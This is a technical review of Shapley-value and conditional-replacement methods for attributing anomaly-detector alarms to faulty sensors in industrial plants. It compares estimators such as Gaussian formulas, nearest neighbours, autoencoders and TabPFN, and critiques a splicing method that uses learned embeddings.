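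The objection about unused inputs applies to Shapley values, but not to replacing one sensor at a time. If a detector ignores a sensor, overwriting that sensor alone leaves the score unchanged, wherever the new readings come from. In the proof, the unused input $X_2$ gets credit in the step where we know $X_2$ and draw $X_1$, because the draws then depend on $X_2$.

Janzing and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional Shapley values on linear models. They took the correct attribution of an input to be its coefficient times its difference from its mean, and the marginal values came closer to this. But for a linear model, that formula is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the comparison assumes that marginal replacement is correct.

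### Choosing by use

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application. In one of their two examples, a bank turns down a loan. The applicant wants to know what would change the decision, so the explanation should be true to the bank's model. They trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used marginal rather than conditional Shapley values.

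This test overwrites each feature while leaving the related ones alone, so it favours marginal values by design. For a linear model, the marginal ranking picks out the features where overwriting makes the most difference. But a real applicant who pays off a debt may change several features at once.

The other example is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to drugs. The model is only a tool for learning about biology, so the explanation should be true to the data. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, picked 40 at random and simulated a drug response equal to the sum of the 40 plus noise. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep a few genes from each correlated group and drop the others. Conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did at each position in the ranking, because they also credit genes that the lasso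 dropped.

Marginal values did about as well as conditional values when they came from an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours. Choosing a better model can therefore sometimes make conditioning unnecessary.

Recent work has largely adopted this view. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, calls the choice unsettled and treats the two versions as estimates of different quantities. The marginal version describes the effect of intervening on a feature, while the conditional version describes which features carry information about the prediction, given how the data arise. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, so asking which of two explanations is correct usually makes little sense. They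 propose a ten-item checklist of assumptions for authors to report.

Software defaults often determine which kind of replacement is used. According to Gnasso, recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use marginal replacement by default. The package shapr, which grew out of the work of Aas and colleagues, offers several conditional estimators. The package xplainfi offers both marginal and conditional versions of a measure of a feature's overall importance.

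### Compromises between the two

ManifoldShap, the method of Taufiq and colleagues, draws replacements marginally but discards every combination that falls outside a region $Z$ around the data:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in Z]$$

In practice, a classifier trained to recognise realistic inputs decides which combinations to keep.

One test of ManifoldShap used two inputs with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that depends on only one of them. Marginal values ranked that input first for all 500 points, while ManifoldShap ranked the unused input first for 4% of them and conditional values did so for more than 30%. In a second version of the test, the model also depended on the other input, but only outside a region holding 99.9% of the data. Marginal values then wrongly ranked the other input first for more than half of the points, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

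ManifoldShap loses some accuracy about what the model computes, and it loses more as the manifold gets thinner. In the proof above, where $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) pass the filter, so ManifoldShap gives the unused input the same 1/4 as conditional replacement. Plant data tend to have thin manifolds because they are subject to many constraints.

The definition is also hard to apply to alarms, because it requires the explained point to lie inside $Z$, and an anomalous window is outside any region that fits normal data closely. Engineers would have to widen $Z$ until it included the fault, which would let in more of the impossible combinations that the method is meant to exclude.

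Joint baseline Shapley takes a different approach. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, keep all the combinations but multiply the model's output by the probability density of the input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

This value function takes replacement values from a fixed baseline $x'$, such as the mean of the data, and weights the model's output by the data density. An impossible combination has a density near zero, so the output there hardly counts. This is provably the only value function that satisfies a particular set of axioms, one of which limits how much the values can change when someone alters the model where data are rare.

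They also show that conditioning doesn't fully prevent manipulation. If the known features form an unlikely combination, every way of completing it is also unlikely, yet the conditional expectation still gives these completions full weight. In a test on census data, they altered a network's behavior off the data manifold while keeping its predictions the same for over 99% of test points. The marginal attribution of sex turned negative, and a conditional estimate based on sampling fell by more than half, while the joint baseline attribution fell only slightly.

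The drawback is that the attributions now explain the output multiplied by the density instead of the output itself. Taufiq and colleagues give a counterexample with two independent standard normal inputs and the model $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. Multiplying by the normal density cancels $x_1$, so the only input the model uses gets an attribution of zero.

The product of score and density works especially poorly for anomaly scores, because readings with high scores usually have low density. In the earlier two-sensor example, the alarm scored 14.8, but its product is about 80 times smaller than that of an ordinary pair of readings with a score of 2.

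Neighbourhood SHAP, from Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, keeps marginal replacement but gives more weight to replacements close to the original values, so the altered inputs stay close to the original input. The weight is proportional to $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the replacement and original values and $\sigma$ is a bandwidth that the user chooses.

Neighbourhood SHAP compares a case with similar cases instead of the whole population. For one very warm day in a model of bike rentals, ordinary SHAP gives temperature a positive attribution because rentals generally rise with temperature, but Neighbourhood SHAP gives it a negative one because rentals fall slightly as temperature rises among similarly warm days.

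When replacements are weighted by their similarity to the suspect reading, the attributions no longer add up to the difference from the overall average, and they depend on the bandwidth. They also become noisier where data are sparse, and distances are much less meaningful in inputs with as many dimensions as a SWaT window. A more basic problem for fault finding is that the weights favour replacements that resemble the suspect reading. If a gauge sticks at an ordinary value, most of the weight goes to nearly the same value, and the gauge's attribution shrinks towards zero.

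*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes another option, which requires a causal diagram of the plant to show how the features affect one another. Setting a valve to "shut" would then also change the expected flow, but setting the flow reading to zero would not change the expected valve position.

### Two questions about one alarm

An engineer debugging a detector wants to know which inputs produced the score, because the detector may be using a sensor it shouldn't or failing to use one it should. An operator looking for a faulty instrument wants to know which reading is wrong, and cares about the detector only as a means of finding out.

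A simple detector shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose a tank has two level gauges, A and B, whose normal readings have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the anomaly score is A's reading. In one alarm, gauge A has failed and reads 4 while B correctly reads 0. In another, the tank is too full and both gauges correctly read 4.

| Method | A has failed | Tank is too full |
|---|---|---|
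| Marginal, single replacement or Shapley value | A 4, B 0 | A 4, B 0 |
| Conditional, single replacement | A 4, B 0 | A 0.4, B 0 |
| Conditional, Shapley value | A 4, B 0 | A 2.2, B 1.8 |

The marginal attributions are the same for both alarms. They describe the detector correctly, since it uses only gauge A, and this is what the engineer needs. But they don't help the operator, because A gets the same attribution whether it is working or faulty.

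Conditional replacement of a single gauge separates the two cases. When B reads 4, A should read about 3.6, so replacing A's reading barely lowers the score. The operator can conclude that the gauge is probably working and the tank is too full. Conditional Shapley values also separate the cases, because they divide the score between the gauges when the tank is too full. But an engineer could wrongly conclude from them that the detector uses B.

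In the gene search of Chen and colleagues, it helps to spread credit over related genes because a biologist wants every informative gene near the top of the list. But an operator usually wants to find one instrument, and spreading credit over healthy sensors can make that harder. This favours conditional replacement of one sensor at a time over conditional Shapley values when a single instrument is faulty, but the method works only if the other sensors are healthy. If both gauges had failed and read 4, A's attribution would again be 0.4, and the operator would wrongly trust it.

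## Estimating what a sensor would normally read, given the others

In the examples so far, we knew the conditional distribution because we had chosen the data's distribution. A plant has only a log of its normal readings, so engineers have to use that log to estimate what a sensor would read given the current readings of the others.

Conditional replacement is difficult partly because it requires estimating many distributions. Replacing one sensor at a time in SWaT takes 51 distributions, one for each sensor given the other 50. Computing Shapley values requires a different distribution for every subset of known sensors.

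The other difficulty is that close matches are rare. If the sensors were independent and matching on one left a tenth of the records, matching on six would leave a millionth. A week of one-second readings has about 600,000 records, so on average less than one would remain. Real sensors depend on one another, so a record that matches on a few of them tends to match on others too, and the number of matches falls more slowly. Still, Aas and colleagues found very few papers that try to estimate the distribution of even one variable given more than three others.

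Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, divide the methods into two groups. Monte Carlo methods draw $K$ sets of replacements for the missing readings $x_{\bar S}$, run the model on each completed input and average the outputs:

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S,\, x_{\bar S}^{(k)}\big)$$

Regression methods produce no replacement readings. They predict the average output directly from the known readings $x_S$.

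On real data nobody knows the true conditional values, so Olsen and colleagues score each method by the squared difference between $f(x)$ and $\hat v(S)$, averaged over all subsets and test points. This error equals the squared distance from the true value function plus an unknown constant, so it can rank the methods but doesn't show how far the best one is from the true function.

### Gaussian formulas

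The simplest way to allow for dependence is to assume that normal readings follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. The only training is to compute the sensors' means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the log. Let $U$ be the set of missing sensors, and let $B = \Sigma_{US}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ hold the coefficients of a linear regression that predicts them from the known ones. Their replacements then come from a normal distribution with

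$$\text{mean} = \mu_U + B\,(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \text{covariance} = \Sigma_{UU} - B\,\Sigma_{SU}$$

The factor of 0.474 and the variance of 0.147 in the earlier three-sensor example come from these formulas. Each subset requires one matrix inversion, plus running the detector on the draws.

The Gaussian formula estimates a sensor's reading as a linear function of the others, but the relationships between sensors in a plant are often nonlinear. Suppose a pipe carries a flow of 2 when its valve is open and its pump is on, and no flow otherwise. If the valve is open half the time and the pump is independently on half the time, the formula predicts a mean flow of 1.5 when the valve is open and the pump is on, 0.5 when only one of these is true, and −0.5 when neither is. It also gives the same nonzero spread in all four states, although the true flow doesn't vary within any of them.

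A Gaussian copula drops the part of the assumption that requires each sensor's readings to be normally distributed. It uses ranks to convert each sensor's readings to a normal scale, applies the formulas there and converts the draws back, so each sensor keeps its own range and distribution shape. Olsen and colleagues tested both versions on measurements of abalone, a shellfish, whose features have an average correlation of 0.89. The error was 1.35 for the plain Gaussian and 1.22 for the copula, against 8.7 for marginal replacement. Both versions require categories such as valve states to be encoded as numbers first.

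### Neighbours among the normal records

Nearest-neighbour sampling needs no training and assumes no particular distribution shape. It measures the distance from the current window to every stored record, using only the known sensors, and takes the missing readings from the $k$ closest records.

In a small example, a flow meter reads 2.5 while its valve is 20% open and its pump runs at 60% speed. The log holds six normal records:

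| Record | Valve (%) | Pump (%) | Flow | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 64 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 68 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 3 | 32 | 76 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 2.0 | 50 |
| 5 | 80 | 60 | 2.0 | 60 |
| 6 | 92 | 81 | 3.0 | 75 |

The distance is the straight-line distance in valve opening and pump speed. With $k = 2$, the replacements are 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.5. The flows in the table are proportional to valve opening times pump speed, so the correct flow here is also about 0.5.

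Let the anomaly score be $25 \times (\text{flow} - 0.5)^2$ in this context, which gives the alarm a score of 100. The meter's attribution then depends on $k$:

| $k$ | Mean replacement | Mean score after replacement | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 99.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 99.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.25 | 97.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 15.75 | 84.25 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 45.92 | 54.08 |

With $k = 6$, every record is a neighbour, so the method is the same as marginal replacement. A large $k$ would distort the attribution more for a healthy meter reading 0.5, changing it from −0.25 at $k = 2$ to −45.9 at $k = 6$.

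A very small $k$ makes the replacement more sensitive to noise, though the effect isn't visible in this log because the readings are so regular. If noise had raised the flow in record 1 by 0.3, the mean replacement would be 0.3 higher at $k = 1$ but only 0.1 higher at $k = 3$.

The distance leaves out the meter under suspicion because including a faulty reading would favour records that resemble it. If we included the reading here, as a percentage of the largest flow in the log, the two nearest records would be 4 and 3, whose flows average 1.5.

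Aas and colleagues use a smoother version, in which every record gets a weight that shrinks with its distance:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_S^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad D_S^2 = \frac{(x_S - x_S^i)^\top \Sigma_{SS}^{-1} (x_S - x_S^i)}{|S|}$$

Here $x^i$ is a stored record and $|S|$ is the number of known features. The bandwidth $\sigma$ plays the same role as $k$, and a very large $\sigma$ again gives marginal replacement. Their procedure for choosing $\sigma$ from the data was so slow that they also tried fixing it at 0.1.

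This method worked well when few features were known and lost to the Gaussian formulas when many were. They therefore combined the two, using weighted neighbours for up to three known features and the Gaussian formulas for the rest. With ten skewed features and 2,000 training records, the average error in the Shapley values was:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Marginal replacement | 1.182 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
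| Weighted neighbours | 0.307 |
| Neighbours up to three features, then Gaussian | 0.199 |

Good neighbours are hard to find when replacing one sensor out of 51, because they have to match on all 50 others. This is one reason to look for neighbours in a learned space with few dimensions instead.

### Generative models that fill in missing readings

A masked variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to complete partial records, whichever readings are missing. The version that Frye and colleagues built has three parts. An encoder turns a complete record into a distribution over a few latent coordinates $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ back into a distribution over readings. A masked encoder receives only the known readings and learns to produce nearly the same distribution over $z$ as the full encoder does. Training maximises

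$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,r(z|x_S)\big)$$

where $q$ is the encoder, $p$ the decoder and $r$ the masked encoder. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second penalises disagreement between the two encoders. (A further term keeps the latent space smooth.) To draw a replacement, one passes the known readings through the masked encoder, draws a $z$ and decodes it.

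A single network covers every subset, and it accepts categories as well as numbers. It doesn't depend on the detector, so engineers can retrain the detector and keep the network. But it takes more computing time. A similar network took Olsen and colleagues nearly 12 hours on the abalone data with eight features, while the Gaussian formulas took under four minutes with seven.

Conditional inference trees generate replacements with less computation. For each subset of known features, a tree splits the normal records on the features in that subset that are statistically related to the missing ones. The replacements come from the records in the same leaf as the record being explained. But each subset needs its own tree, which Olsen and colleagues judged infeasible for census data with 14 features.

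### Predicting the score directly

Any regression model that learns to predict the detector's score from the known readings estimates $v(S)$, because the conditional expectation minimises the expected squared error. One can train a separate model for every subset, or a single surrogate model for all of them. The surrogate receives zeros in place of the missing readings, along with flags that mark which ones are missing.

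The number of subsets limits both designs. Pairing 1,000 records with every subset produces 254,000 training rows when there are eight features and 65.5 million when there are sixteen. On the census data, most of the surrogates ran out of memory, while separate random forests finished after 98 days of processor time. Frye and colleagues avoid building the full table by drawing subsets at random during training.

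They also compared a surrogate with their generative model on four datasets, and the surrogate was more accurate on all of them. In one, a survey of drug use with ten yes-or-no features, they could compute the smallest achievable error, 0.0436. Marginal replacement had an error of 0.0634, the generative model 0.0536 and the surrogate 0.0441. The generative model removed about half of the avoidable error in marginal replacement, and the surrogate removed nearly all of it. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many runs of the model being explained, but it has to be retrained whenever that model changes.

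Olsen and colleagues found that a regression method does best when it has the same form as the model it explains. For instance, random forests were the most accurate for explaining a random forest. Regression methods are slow to train, but they then produce an explanation almost instantly, which suits an operator responding to an alarm.

If a surrogate for an anomaly detector is trained on normal windows, its training data contains only low scores, so it will tend to predict a low score even if a second faulty sensor remains among the known readings. A Monte Carlo method runs the detector itself on the completed window, where the second fault can still raise the score.

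### Tabular foundation models

Training a separate neural network for each subset takes too long to be practical. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids this training by using TabPFN, a network already trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a table of examples together with new rows and predicts the missing column for those rows in one pass, without adjusting its weights. To estimate $v(S)$, one gives TabPFN the known features of the normal records, with the model's output as the column to predict.

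They first tested it on simulated data with eight Gaussian features and 1,000 training records. The correlation between neighbouring features ranged from 0 to 0.9, and the function to be explained combined cosine terms with two interactions. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods, and at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 it also beat the generative models. The Gaussian formulas were still more accurate, as expected with Gaussian data. A single pass took 64 seconds in total and was almost as accurate as averaging eight passes, which took 210 seconds.

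They then repeated the earlier comparison on five real datasets. The last column shows the best of the six TabPFN variants they tried with a separate table for each subset, and a dash means the method can't handle the data's categories.

| Data (features) | Marginal | Gaussian | Weighted neighbours | Masked autoencoder | Best other regression | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numeric (7) | 8.679 | 1.349 | 1.540 | 1.182 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
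| Abalone, all (8) | 9.144 | – | – | 1.180 | 1.185 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes (10) | 0.196 | 0.127 | 0.143 | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine (11) | 0.145 | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Census (14) | 0.041 | – | – | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

TabPFN came first on three datasets by small margins, but its advantage in speed was larger. On the full abalone data it took about 4 minutes, compared with nearly 12 hours for the masked autoencoder, although TabPFN ran on a graphics card and the autoencoder on an ordinary processor.

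Olsen and Christensen describe its results on the last two datasets, where the models to explain are built from decision trees, as slightly worse than those of tree-based regression. This understates the gap on the wine data, where the two variants with extra training on real data had errors of 0.129 and 0.130, against 0.071 for random forests. The other four had errors between 0.142 and 0.145, about the same as marginal replacement. Isolation forests are also built from trees, so a plant that uses one as its detector could have the same problem.

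TabPFN also did badly when it received the full table once and had to treat each new row's unknown features as missing values. On the numeric abalone data, the default version's error rose to 6.5. Olsen and Christensen suspect that its training tables rarely had whole columns missing. Adding examples with the right columns blanked out, and using a separate table for each subset size, reduced the error to 1.163.

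None of the five datasets has more than 14 features, and none is a time series. With 51 sensors, a separate table for every subset is infeasible, but replacing one sensor at a time would need only 51 tables.

### Sparse data and strong assumptions

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, split the error of any of these methods into two parts. Write $\hat\phi_N$ for the attribution estimated from $N$ records, $\hat\phi_\infty$ for what the same method would give with unlimited data, and $\phi$ for the true conditional value:

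$$\hat\phi_N - \phi = \underbrace{(\hat\phi_N - \hat\phi_\infty)}_{\text{observation bias}} + \underbrace{(\hat\phi_\infty - \phi)}_{\text{structural bias}}$$

Observation bias comes from having too few records, and structural bias comes from false assumptions. Reducing one usually increases the other. In the flow-meter example, setting $k = 1$ bases the estimate on a single record, while setting $k = 6$ means assuming that the valve and the pump don't matter.

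Exact matching on unique values gives every feature equal credit, which is an extreme case of observation bias. In the paper's example, the model is $f = 10x_2$ and one of 100 records is the outlier (5, 1). No other record has $x_1 = 5$, so $x_1$ gets half the credit for the output of 10, although the model doesn't use it and it carries no information about $x_2$. Structural bias instead hides real relations. For example, marginal replacement can give very different credit to two sensors that carry the same information.

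Zhao and colleagues used bike-rental and census data to measure how quickly observation bias falls as the number of records grows, treating the full training set as if it were unlimited. The bias levelled off at about 1,000 records with marginal replacement. With a surrogate network, it was still much higher than with the other methods at 10,000 census records.

A large dataset doesn't make estimates reliable in regions with few records. In one experiment, a pure noise feature was near 0 in 99.9% of records and near 10 in the rest. A surrogate trained on all the records gave this feature high importance when it was near 10. A plant's start-up and cleaning cycles are similarly rare in its log, so a flexible estimator deserves the least trust when an alarm occurs during one of them.

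### Confidence intervals

All these methods return a number without a margin of error. Gnasso provides a margin of error for a measure of a feature's average importance over the whole dataset. This measure is a Shapley value whose payoff is how accurately the known features predict the model's output.

The method fits a Gaussian copula on two thirds of the records and evaluates the remaining third, rotating the thirds until every record has been evaluated. For each record, it samples 30 random orders of the features and makes 20 conditional draws at each step. Squaring the error of a noisy average would make the error look too large. To avoid this bias, the method splits the draws into two batches of ten, computes the error from each, and multiplies the two errors. The mean over all records is the estimate, and the spread between records gives its standard error.

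In simulations with 500 records and five independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.6, their intervals contained it 93% and 78% of the time, and at 0.9 only 73% and 68%. More data doesn't fix the low coverage for near-duplicate features, because the standard error remains too small even as the estimate converges. Using the wrong copula also lowers coverage. When the two features were most closely tied at low values, a pattern that a Gaussian copula can't represent, coverage was 80% and 88%.

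The intervals don't apply to a single alarm. Gnasso notes that an interval for one data point would require estimates from the few records close to that point. For features with a correlation above about 0.9, Gnasso recommends a bootstrap or a single importance for the whole group. With two redundant level gauges, the operator would learn from a grouped importance that one of the pair is suspect, but not which one.

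## Choosing replacements from neighbours in a learned space

Few stored windows closely match an alarm on all the other sensors, so Mishra and colleagues compress each window to eight or ten numbers and compare those numbers to find similar windows. Their method appeared at the ECML PKDD machine-learning conference in September 2026 and is a form of nearest-neighbour sampling with a learned measure of similarity.

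### The algorithm

The preparation uses only normal operation. Engineers standardise each sensor's readings, cut the log into windows of 50 time steps and train an embedding $g$, a function that turns a window into a few coordinates. The detector is separate and can be of any kind. When a window $W$ sets off an alarm, the calculation for sensor $j$ has four steps:

1. Find the $K$ normal windows whose context is nearest to the context of $W$ in the embedding. Mishra and colleagues use $K = 3$.
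2. Take sensor $j$'s trajectory from one of these neighbours and splice it into $W$ in place of sensor $j$'s own. The other 50 trajectories stay as they were in the alarm.
3. Run the detector on the spliced window and record how far the score drops.
4. Do the same with the other neighbours and average the drops.

If $W^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th neighbour, the attribution is

$$\hat\phi_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[f(W) - f\big(W_{-j},\, W^{(k)}_j\big)\Big]$$

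Repeating this for every sensor gives the ranking.

### A splice with invented numbers

Take a pipe with a valve, a pressure gauge and a flow meter, and windows of four steps. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each sensor reads 1 when the valve is open and 0 when it is shut. In the alarm window the valve shuts after step 2 and the pressure drops with it, but the flow meter sticks at 1:

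| Sensor | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressure | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The detector adds up the squared differences between every pair of sensors at every step. The alarm scores 4 because the flow reading differs from the other two sensors' readings at two steps. The log holds four normal windows, in which the valve stays open for one, two, three or all four steps. All three sensors match throughout these windows, so each window scores 0.

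For the flow meter, the context is the valve and the pressure. To keep the example short, we compare contexts by their actual readings, without an embedding. The nearest normal window is the one with the valve open for two steps, followed by those with one and three:

| Valve open in the neighbour | Flow spliced in | Score after splicing | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 4 |
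| 3 steps | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 step | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |

The flow meter's attribution is the average drop, 2.67. The same calculation gives 0 for the valve and the pressure gauge, so the ranking is right. But two of the three spliced windows still contain a step where the flow does not match the valve, even though each flow trajectory came from normal operation.

### Replacing short segments to find the onset

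A variant of the method estimates when the fault began. It replaces sensor $j$'s reading at a single step $\tau$, or in a short segment around it, with the neighbours' readings at the same position in the window. Repeating this for every sensor and step gives a map of attributions. Summing the map over sensors at each step gives a curve that should rise when the fault begins.

In the example, the flow meter's attributions at the four steps are 0, −0.67, 1.33 and 2, and the other two sensors get 0 throughout. The meter's attribution turns positive at step 3, when the meter went wrong.

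The four numbers add up to 2.67, the meter's attribution for the whole window. This holds only because the detector scores each step separately, though Mishra and colleagues treat it as a general property. Suppose the score were the square of the sum of two excess readings, one from each of two steps and each equal to 1. Replacing both readings would lower the score from 4 to 0, but replacing either one alone would lower it by 3, so the single-step attributions would add up to 6 instead of 4. An autoencoder that compresses 50 steps together also makes the score depend on how the steps combine, so its onset map can imply a different ranking of sensors from the one that whole trajectories give.

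Replacing a single time step can also create a sudden jump in a trajectory that normally changes smoothly, and the detector may respond to that jump. Replacing a longer segment reduces this problem but makes the onset less precise.

### The variational autoencoder

The first of the two embeddings is the encoder of a variational autoencoder. For each window $X$, the encoder outputs a normal distribution over eight latent coordinates, with means $\mu_l$ and variances $\sigma_l^2$. The decoder rebuilds the window as $\hat X$ from a random draw. Retrieval uses only the means, so a window always gets the same coordinates. Training on normal windows minimises

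$$3\sum_{t,i}\big(X_{t,i}-\hat X_{t,i}\big)^2 \;-\; \frac12\sum_{l=1}^{8}\big(1+\log\sigma_l^2-\mu_l^2-\sigma_l^2\big) \;+\; \sum_t\big(\bar X_t-\bar{\hat X}_t\big)^2$$

where $t$ runs over time steps, $i$ runs over sensors and a bar marks the average over all sensors at one step. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second keeps the latent distributions close to a standard normal one, which discourages gaps in the latent space. The third penalises errors in the average reading at each step.

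None of the terms involves the distance between two windows. Windows with similar coordinates have similar readings only if the network rebuilds both of them well. The distance between $W$ and a neighbour $W'$ is at most the sum of the error in rebuilding $W$, the distance between the two rebuilt windows, and the error in rebuilding $W'$. When the coordinates nearly coincide and $W'$ is normal, the last two are small, but the error in rebuilding $W$ is usually large for an alarm window. Some of that error comes from the faulty sensor and does no harm, since the splice removes its readings. The rest may be a real mismatch in the context.

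Mishra and colleagues plot SWaT windows in embeddings of 4 to 32 dimensions, and the normal and anomalous windows overlap heavily. They take this as a reason to compare an alarm with similar normal states. The overlap also means that a short distance between an alarm and a normal window in the embedding is no evidence that the alarm's context is normal.

### How UMAP builds its neighbour graph

The other embedding is UMAP, with ten dimensions and 30 neighbours. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe it in two stages. The first links each data point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1. A neighbour at distance $d$ gets the weight

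$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\, d-\rho)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and the algorithm sets $\sigma$ so that the $k$ weights add up to $\log_2 k$. Both $\rho$ and $\sigma$ differ from point to point. If one point gives a link the weight $a$ and the other gives it $b$, the final weight is $a + b - ab$.

With $k = 4$, neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 get the weights 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. Neighbours at distances 101, 102, 103 and 104 get the same weights, because the formula subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour. A point far from all the others therefore has links as strong as those of a point in the middle of a cluster.

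UMAP's second stage places the points in the low-dimensional space, pulling linked points together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) lists UMAP as a method that preserves neighbours rather than distances. UMAP may therefore retrieve the right neighbours, but its distances don't measure how similar they are to the alarm.

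Even the choice of the three nearest windows is partly arbitrary. Mishra and colleagues set UMAP's minimum distance to 0.1. Moving two linked points closer than this barely improves the fit, so the exact order of points within that distance is weak evidence of similarity. The layout also depends on random sampling. Mishra and colleagues fix the random seed, which makes a run repeatable, but another seed could select other neighbours. McInnes and colleagues found that UMAP's layout changed less than that of t-SNE, an older method, when they embedded only part of a dataset, but they measured the whole layout, not the order of the closest few points.

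Han (2026), in *Quantifying local and global fidelity of nonlinear embeddings*, measured how many of each point's ten true nearest neighbours an embedding keeps, using several large datasets. In the four main applications, which included cell atlases and text collections, the best method, a refinement of t-SNE, kept between 12% and 46% of them after a correction for chance. UMAP kept fewer. These embeddings had two dimensions, and ten would probably keep more neighbours.

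### Placing an alarm window in the embedding

The embedding is fitted without the alarm window. A variational autoencoder can encode that window directly, but standard UMAP learns only the positions of its training points and needs a further procedure to place new ones. *Transforming New Data with UMAP*, a tutorial for the standard umap-learn software, assumes that new data follow the same distribution as the training data, which is usually untrue of an alarm window.

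The umap-learn tutorial *Transforming New Data with Parametric UMAP* fits UMAP to images of handwritten digits with every 2 removed, then adds the 2s. Many of them landed on clusters of other digits, and the rest were scattered between clusters. A neural-network version of UMAP had a similar problem until it was retrained with 2s included. A new kind of fault could likewise land among normal windows it doesn't resemble.

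Unusual points can stay separate in the learned space if they were in the data used to fit it. In umap-learn's *Outlier detection using UMAP*, a standard outlier detector found many odd-looking digits in a default UMAP embedding, in some ways odder than those it found in the original images. The tutorial also describes a setting that keeps outliers further apart but makes the overall layout somewhat worse. Including unusual points in the fit is little help with faults that have never happened before, since there are no examples of them to include.

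### The cost of retrieval and scoring

A week of SWaT data gives about 600,000 windows if a new window starts every second. Comparing an alarm window with all of them takes about 1.5 billion subtractions using the original readings, but only 4.8 million if eight latent coordinates represent each window.

The saving is smaller if each sensor needs its own neighbours. With the original readings, one pass is enough for all 51 sensors, because the squared distance is a sum over sensors and subtracting sensor $j$'s share leaves it out. This subtraction isn't available in a learned embedding. Embedding the context separately for each sensor takes 51 embeddings of the alarm and 51 of every stored window, or about 31 million in all, although engineers can compute the stored ones in advance.

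Another drawback of UMAP is that the standard software has to find a new window's neighbours in the original readings before it can place the window in the embedding. An approximate search makes this fast, but the method already has a list of neighbours in the original space before it searches the embedding.

After retrieval, the detector scores $51 \times 3 = 153$ spliced windows per alarm. A full onset map, with a separate replacement at each of the 50 steps, requires scoring 7,650 windows.

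### Real neighbours and hybrid windows

According to Mishra and colleagues, conditioning on the context keeps the replacements "within the normal data manifold". This is true of the neighbour, which is a real window from normal operation. But the detector scores a hybrid that takes one trajectory from the neighbour and the other 50 from the alarm window.

If the neighbour's context matched the alarm's exactly, the hybrid would be identical to the neighbour and the claim would hold. Otherwise the two have the same trajectory for sensor $j$ and differ only in the context, so

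$$\big\lVert (W_{-j},\, W'_j) - W' \big\rVert = \lVert W_{-j} - W'_{-j} \rVert$$

The right-hand side is the distance between the two contexts in the original readings. It bounds the distance from the hybrid to the nearest normal window, so if the contexts are close in the original readings, the hybrid is close to the manifold. A small distance in the embedding does not guarantee this, because an embedding can map very different windows to nearly the same coordinates.

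Whether a distance counts as small depends on where the mismatch lies. In SWaT, a mismatch of 0.28 standard deviations in each of the 2,500 context readings gives a distance of 14 and may be only noise. If a valve is open half the time, two windows that match except that the valve is open in one and shut in the other are also 14 apart. The hybrid may then combine a shut valve with the flow of an open one.

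### Leaving the suspect sensor out

The embedding takes complete windows of 2,550 numbers, but a context has only 2,500. Mishra and colleagues write the distance between embedded contexts as if $g$ could take either, and their equations have no rule for filling the gap. They also describe the retrieval step in several ways that don't agree:

- Two equations compare contexts in the original readings, without an embedding.
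- Another equation compares embedded contexts.
- The formula for the autoencoder's embedding encodes the whole window, including sensor $j$.
- The model description applies UMAP to the windows themselves, while a later passage applies it to the autoencoder's latent space.
- An appendix says the match uses the "non-anomalous sensors", which would require deciding beforehand which sensors those are.

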